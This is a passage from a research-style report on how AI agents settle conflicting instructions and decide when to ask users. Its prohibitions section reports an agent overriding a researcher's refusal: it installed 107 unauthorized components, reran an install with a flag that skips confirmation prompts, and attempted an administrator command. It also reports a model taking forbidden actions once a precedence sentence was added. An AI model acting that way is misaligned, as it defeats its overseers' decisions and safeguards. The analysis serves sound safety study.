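Without the sentence, neither source won consistently. With it, the two stronger models followed the skill in most cases, though Llama-3.3-70B still followed the memory in 17% of format conflicts. The smallest model went against the sentence in most runs with factual and procedural conflicts. The two drops in that model's column could be chance, so they don't show that the sentence backfired.

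Pandey also swapped the order of the two sources in the prompt. When the skill came second, closer to the request, all three models followed it more often in factual and procedural conflicts, by 6 to 28 percentage points. In format conflicts, both Llama models followed it less often, and GPT-OSS-20B didn't change. These results are a problem for any order of precedence that relies on later text overriding earlier text, as Codex's does. The models that run in Codex are much stronger and may be less sensitive to position, but Pandey didn't test them.

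In 89% of runs, the agent's response did not mention the conflict. When the agent acted through a tool, it almost never wrote any text. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the tests apparently ended with the tool call, whereas a deployed agent usually writes a closing message. Pandey's sentence had one clear drawback here, which is that GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user in 11 runs with it, compared with 31 without it.

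### Following a longer order

Ranking two sources is the simplest case. ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has up to 12 levels of authority. Half of its 853 tasks are short Python problems with conflicting style rules on things like naming, indentation and quotation marks. Each rule is labelled with its rank. The researchers assigned the ranks at random, so a model can't guess the winner from the rule's topic. To pass, a solution has to work and follow every winning rule.

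The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

The low scores don't mean that models get most conflicts wrong. A coding task has six winning rules on average. If a model followed each one 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would follow all six about 61% of the time:

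$$0.92^6 \approx 0.61$$

GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks when allowed to reason at length. So it probably resolves most individual conflicts correctly, but has many chances to make a mistake in a task with many conflicts.

Scores were 7 to 24 percentage points lower with 12 priority levels and up to 11 conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts. Some of that drop may be due to the extra text, because the researchers added losing rules while keeping the number of winning rules the same.

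How the prompt expressed the order also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ranks (1 beats 2) with scores (82 beats 61), GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the coding tasks. For five of the six models tested, changing the scores by up to three, without changing their order, altered whether a solution passed in 8% to 17% of tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of this.

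These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the results support keeping the ranking short and using software to remove overruled instructions before they reach the model, so that it can't misapply the ranking to them. Claude Code's path-specific rules already do some of this filtering.

### Four principles and where they fail

ManyIH-Bench takes the ranks as given, so it can't show which source should rank higher. Four principles are common in the published orders or the reasons behind them.

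Ranking explicit statements above inferred preferences usually makes sense, but it gives the wrong answer when the written rule is out of date, as in all 40 projects with outdated instruction files.

When instructions conflict, Codex and Claude Code follow the more specific one. Whoever writes a rule for one folder probably knows the broader rule and wants an exception. But some rules are broad because they are meant to have no exceptions. Suppose a company forbids writing customers' names to log files, but someone debugging the payments service left a line in the payments folder's instruction file asking for full requests in the logs. If the agent follows the folder's rule, customers' names end up in the logs. Under Anthropic's rule about file locations, even an organization-wide instruction file seems to rank below a project's own file when they conflict.

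Favoring the most recent source works well within a conversation, because people change their minds as they go, but it works less well across sessions. If the developer asked for camelCase in a throwaway script on Monday and the system saved that as a preference, the note would be newer than a rule the team wrote last year, even though the developer never meant the request to replace that rule. Position in the prompt is also a poor substitute for a date, since the last file that Codex loads may be the oldest.

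A fourth approach is to follow the preferences of whoever owns what the choice affects. An agent working for a visiting developer should use the team's naming conventions in shared code, because the team owns it, but can explain its work in Portuguese if the developer prefers it, because the developer owns the conversation. This largely reconciles GitHub's order with Codex's. Llama-3.3-70B behaved roughly this way in Pandey's baseline tests, where it followed the developer's skill in more than 80% of factual and procedural conflicts but the user's memory in about two-thirds of format conflicts.

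Deciding by ownership fails when someone other than the owner bears the consequences. In the endpoint project, the team that runs the service owns the code that returns identifiers. If that team switches the identifiers from numbers to strings, the mobile team's app may break, so the mobile team has more at stake even though it is only a visitor in that repository.

It seems best for an agent to start by identifying whose choice it is, because that determines which comparisons of specificity and recency matter. The agent could then prefer that person's or team's more specific statements, and use recency only to choose between statements with the same scope. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

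The name of the overdue-task function belongs to the team, so it is fairly clear that the developer's remembered preference shouldn't decide it. The instruction file and the existing code still conflict, and the dates in the Git history may show whether the file's rule is stale or new. If the developer were writing a private script outside the project, the remembered preference would take priority.

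### Prohibitions

Ranking prohibitions with ordinary preferences can be dangerous. A team can fix a badly named variable in a minute, but a prohibition often exists because the forbidden action is hard to undo.

Pandey's permission conflicts show how this can happen. GPT-OSS-20B respected the user's prohibition in 72% of runs without the added sentence, but took the forbidden action in 90% of runs with it, even though the sentence didn't mention permissions or safety. A developer who adds such a sentence to settle disagreements about server addresses and report formats could unknowingly remove a user's protection against unapproved database migrations.

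One solution is to exempt prohibitions from the order of precedence, so that the agent doesn't take an irreversible action if either source forbids it. Pandey favours the restrictive instruction as the safer default because an agent can usually act later but often can't undo what it has done. This seems right in general, though waiting can also do harm. In one of Pandey's examples, a user has forbidden emails to clients after 5 p.m., while a skill requires an immediate reply to urgent requests at any hour. If the agent stays silent, a client whose system has failed might lose a night's business.

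Even the highest-ranked prohibition is only text, and it works only if the model follows it. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an incident in a university lab that used several agents. The lead researcher had decided against installing a developer tool. An oversight agent passed this on to the main agent as an instruction to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged it. The main agent also had standing instructions to ask first about anything uncertain, but to be resourceful before asking.

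Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for the agent to discuss, then wrote "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval. Within about ten minutes, it had installed 107 unauthorized components, overwritten the list of its 17 existing skills, and tried to run a command with administrator rights.

The model violated the prohibition even though it was only six hours old and more specific than the advice to be resourceful. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the model gave the general advice too much weight, though a single incident can't establish the cause.

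The logs are more informative about which safeguards held. The first attempt to install the tool stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent reran the command with an option that skips such prompts. The administrator command failed because the operating system refused permission. The agent stopped when the researcher noticed and told it to.

Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce earlier refusals rather than leave them as messages for the agent to remember. Claude Code's `permissions.deny` setting does this by blocking particular tools, commands or file paths "regardless of what Claude decides to do". Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md`, by contrast, as guidance that the model might not follow. OpenAI recommends keeping a structured record of what an agent may do, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce the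 limits.

Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. It can block a payment above $500 or an email sent after five o'clock, but it can't reliably detect an email that would embarrass the user, so the model still has to judge that. Naming conventions are much easier to check, so a team that wants snake_case can automatically reject camelCase names, whichever source the agent followed.

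## When should an agent act on an inference, and when should it ask?

Even when an agent follows the right source, it is often only fairly sure what the user wants. It can act on its best guess or stop and ask, and either can waste the user's time.

Suppose a question costs the user $q$ minutes and the answer settles the matter. If the agent's inference is right with probability $p$ and a mistake costs $C$ minutes, acting loses $(1-p)C$ minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask when

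$$(1-p)\,C > q$$

In the endpoint project, the probability that the team wanted numeric identifiers was 0.74 if developers had made six separate decisions and 0.54 if they had copied one template. With a two-minute question, the rule gives:

| How the handlers came about | Expected loss if a mistake costs 5 minutes | Expected loss if it costs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate decisions (0.74) | 1.3 minutes, so act | 5.2 minutes, so ask |
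| Six copies of one template (0.54) | 2.3 minutes, so ask | 9.2 minutes, so ask |

These loss estimates are somewhat high because they count numbers as a mistake whenever the team doesn't specifically want them. The calculation assumed that such a team doesn't care either way, so it would accept numbers too.

An agent needs a confidence of at least $1 - q/C$ before acting, which is 60% for the five-minute mistake and 90% for the twenty-minute one. No single threshold suits both. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask needlessly in the top left cell. It would also act when 95% sure, even if a mistake would take an hour to fix, where the expected loss is three minutes and a question takes two.

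*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind, which weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Where asking carried a high penalty, it scored up to 1.36 points higher on the paper's utility scale.

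An agent gains nothing by asking a question if every answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in a benchmark where an agent plans for someone who knows facts missing from the records. For each missing fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learned it. The benchmark also includes control cases in which the missing fact wouldn't change the plan, so not knowing a fact isn't enough reason to ask about it.

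### What the rule leaves out

The rule relies on the agent's own confidence, so an overconfident agent asks too few questions. For example, an agent that mistakes six copies for six separate decisions calculates an expected loss of 1.3 minutes instead of 2.3, and acts when it should ask.

The harm from a mistake can be even harder to estimate, especially if nobody can undo it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an email will go to the wrong client. If that would waste an hour, the expected loss is 36 seconds and the agent should send the email. If it would waste a working day, the expected loss is almost five minutes and the agent should ask first. The agent may have no good way to tell which estimate is closer, so it makes sense to ask by default before irreversible actions.

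The time spent on questions also adds up. The endpoint request left six choices open, and six separate two-minute questions would take 12 minutes, perhaps longer than some developers would need to write the endpoint. Asking them all in one message would help. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 users, found that the agents' communication itself became a burden, and one participant called it "just too much to take". The agents also made wrong assumptions about users, so communicating less would not have solved every problem.

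An answer the agent can reuse is worth more than the rule suggests. If the team is about to add ten endpoints and a wrong inference would cause the same five-minute mistake in each, the expected loss at 0.74 confidence is 13 minutes. Asking once would prevent that loss, provided the system records the answer.

The most serious gap is that an agent can apply the rule only to choices it has noticed. If it doesn't recognize that the identifier format is a choice, it won't calculate a probability for it.

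### Details that only the user knows

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, measured both whether agents notice what is missing and whether they look for it in the right place. The benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. All of them are for one fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events. Each task leaves out details of one or both of two kinds:

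- **Inferable:** the history contains enough evidence to settle the detail.
- **Ask-only:** the history doesn't contain it, so the agent has to ask.

When asked to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask about the time and the number of people. A language model plays the user, Jordan, and answers only what the agent asks. Where possible, the researchers chose values for these missing details that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent would rarely succeed by accepting what was already on the screen.

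Every agent received the full history and a prompt to settle open details from it first, and to ask about any important ones it couldn't settle with confidence.

| Agent | Tasks completely right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
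| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Agents inferred most of the inferable details correctly but asked about fewer than half of the ask-only details, which they could not infer. Between 23% and 40% of their questions were still unnecessary because the answer was in the history, the detail was irrelevant or the agent had already asked. Kimi got far more ask-only details right than it asked about. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Kimi guessed some of the details correctly.

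Operating the phone was a much smaller problem. Opus completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but often got details such as the time or number of people wrong. The agents also phrased nearly all their questions clearly, so better wording wouldn't help much.

Ning and colleagues read all the failed runs from Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found four kinds of personalization error:

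| | The agent never noticed the choice | The agent noticed it but got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only** | It booked a round trip on the app's default dates | It booked a car for at most four people for a ride "with friends", when the group was five |
| **Inferable** | It ignored Jordan's habit of choosing bar seats at Japanese pubs | It recorded a run as the "usual morning workout", though Jordan had switched to cycling |

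At least one of these errors occurred in 89% of Sonnet's failed runs and 84% of Qwen's. Qwen's reasoning often raised the possibility of asking before it settled on a guess. A better estimate of the downsides of asking and of guessing might help in those cases, but it wouldn't have helped with the default travel dates, which the agent never treated as a choice.

More history didn't fix this either. When Qwen received the 50 most relevant events, its score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history didn't raise it further. Its score on ask-only details barely changed, and the share of those details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as its history grew. A long history may make an agent less likely to ask, even when the history doesn't contain the detail it needs.

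Agents did ask more questions when they met an obvious obstacle. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many as they did on average.

### The price of asking more

Ning and colleagues then added a step in which two of the agents listed what they couldn't determine from the history and asked about it before starting work.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
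|---|---|---|
| Tasks completely right | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Ask-only details it asked about | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 → 1.37 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

For Sonnet, this means about 147 more questions across the benchmark and 19 more tasks completely right, or nearly eight questions for each extra success. If each question takes the user two minutes, the step is worthwhile when a failed task would lose the user more than about 15 minutes. A flight booked on the wrong dates could plausibly do that, but a grocery order with the wrong brand of yoghurt probably wouldn't. If the user can answer in ten seconds, the step is worthwhile for almost any task.

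*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in engineering, where agents turned written briefs into problems for software that optimizes the shape of a part. Letting the agents ask questions corrected all six of the main model's remaining misreadings, but it led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then limited questions to items that the agent had tagged as assumed. This eliminated the questions about complete briefs, but three correct results were lost because the agent tagged items as assumed and then didn't ask about them.

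*iPrefBench* is a good test of whether agents recognize what they can't know, but a poor guide to how often they should ask in ordinary use. Reviewers revised the history wherever the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, so the benchmark contains few cases like the 0.74 and 0.54 in the endpoint project. It also counts every wrong detail equally, whether it is a seat at the bar or a flight date. The researchers avoided default values, so guessing fails more often in the benchmark than it would for a user whose preferences are usually ordinary.

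### Acting and naming the assumption

An agent can also act on its inference and tell the user what it assumed. After writing the endpoint, it might add, "I used numeric identifiers because the six existing handlers do." The user needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong, and can then correct it early.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats such corrections as information. Its method compares the expected result of asking before acting with that of acting first and then acting again after the user's correction. Acting first can therefore be a sensible way to learn what a user wants, as long as the user is there to object and the first attempt does no lasting harm.

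Whether this beats asking depends on how often users notice the mistake. Suppose that reading the sentence takes 0.2 minutes, that fixing the identifiers immediately costs three minutes, and that fixing them after other code depends on them costs 20. If the user notices a wrong assumption with probability $d$, the expected cost is

$$0.2 + (1-p)\,\bigl[\,3d + 20(1-d)\,\bigr]$$

At $p = 0.74$, naming the assumption takes 3.2 minutes on average if users notice half of the mistakes and 1.4 minutes if they notice nine in ten. Asking takes two minutes, so naming the assumption is better only if users notice more than about 77% of the mistakes. At $p = 0.54$, they would have to notice more than about 95%.

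Nobody seems to have measured that proportion in everyday use. The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a user study in which people reviewed an agent's work using an overview that listed the agent's assumptions. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Three wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Two worried that an overview with few or no assumptions was leaving something out.

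So people can spot assumptions they disagree with when they are reviewing an agent's work. But these participants knew that reviewing was their job. Busy users who see an assumption stated in one sentence at the end of a long reply will probably miss more of the ones they disagree with. Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants also gave useful corrections when shown descriptions of their preferences, but that experiment had also asked them to review the descriptions.

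Stating an assumption also leaves the user to correct it if it is wrong. Claude Code reported nearly every conflict between the code and an outdated instruction file, but it still mostly followed the file.

The timing of a stated assumption matters as much as its wording. In OpenAI's example of the trip to London, the assistant states its assumptions about flights and budget before it books anything, while the user can still easily correct them. For a purchase or a message to a client, stating them afterwards is too late to be useful. For an endpoint that the developer will review anyway, a note with the finished code is usually enough, and it lets the developer see what the assumption led to. Neither approach helps with preferences that people form only as they learn about their options, since a user who has never heard of lug depth can't object to an assumption about it.

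### Finding a wrong inference afterwards

If nobody catches the assumption at the time, the user may still find it in the system's memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary lets users see the highlights of the information ChatGPT has about them, add or update information, and specify which topics it should bring up. In May 2026, OpenAI also added a list of memory sources for individual answers. The list shows "some of the context" behind an answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. It can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails, and users may be able to mark a source as not relevant.

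OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources may not show every factor that shaped an answer. A wrong inference could also return after a user deletes it. If the user deletes the remembered information and turns memory off, the old chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them when the user turns memory on again.

Google launched a similar summary for its Gemini assistant in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and preferences. Users can edit the page directly and see a history of changes. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested the summary by deleting the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it retained the information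 that she had changed something about cats. Ellis also found that asking Gemini what it remembers gave inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers.

Gemini can also learn from connected apps such as Gmail. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that when a user deletes or changes something in one of those apps, Gemini's behaviour may take days to reflect it.

Plain-text memory files, such as Claude Code's, are less convenient but easier to check thoroughly. The user can read the notes themselves instead of a summary of them, and can search them for a word. Each of these tools suits some errors better than others:

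| Error | Memory summary | Sources for one answer | Plain-text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false note | Visible, unless the summary omits it | May be visible if it affected the answer | Visible |
| A true note used in the wrong situation | Looks correct | May show that the note affected the answer | Looks correct |
| An assistant's suggestion recorded as the user's preference | May look plausible | May lead back to the original chat | May look plausible |
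| A rule that only removes things | May be missing | The user has little reason to look | Visible to anyone who reads the file |
| A preference the system never recorded | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Rules that only remove things are the hardest to catch, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Illingworth's outdated rule about peer-reviewed papers went unnoticed for months for this reason. A list of the sources behind the answer might have included the rule, but people tend to open such a list when an answer seems odd, and an answer made up of good papers doesn't seem odd.

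ChatGPT users can create a rule like this with one click. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the chat or file it came from. An injured runner who uses it to dismiss the topic of running may not notice, a year later, that ChatGPT's holiday suggestions never include a good place to run. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a list of dismissed topics that would remind them.

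Users can look for such gaps by making the same request with and without memory. ChatGPT lets users start a temporary chat that ignores their memories and custom instructions. Anything that regularly appears there but never in ordinary chats may point to a hidden rule. The request has to be repeated several times in each kind of chat, because answers vary between attempts anyway.

It would be easier for the agent to state both what it assumed and what it left out. If it had written "I skipped 14 papers that weren't peer-reviewed," Illingworth could have spotted the old rule as soon as it began to exclude papers he wanted.
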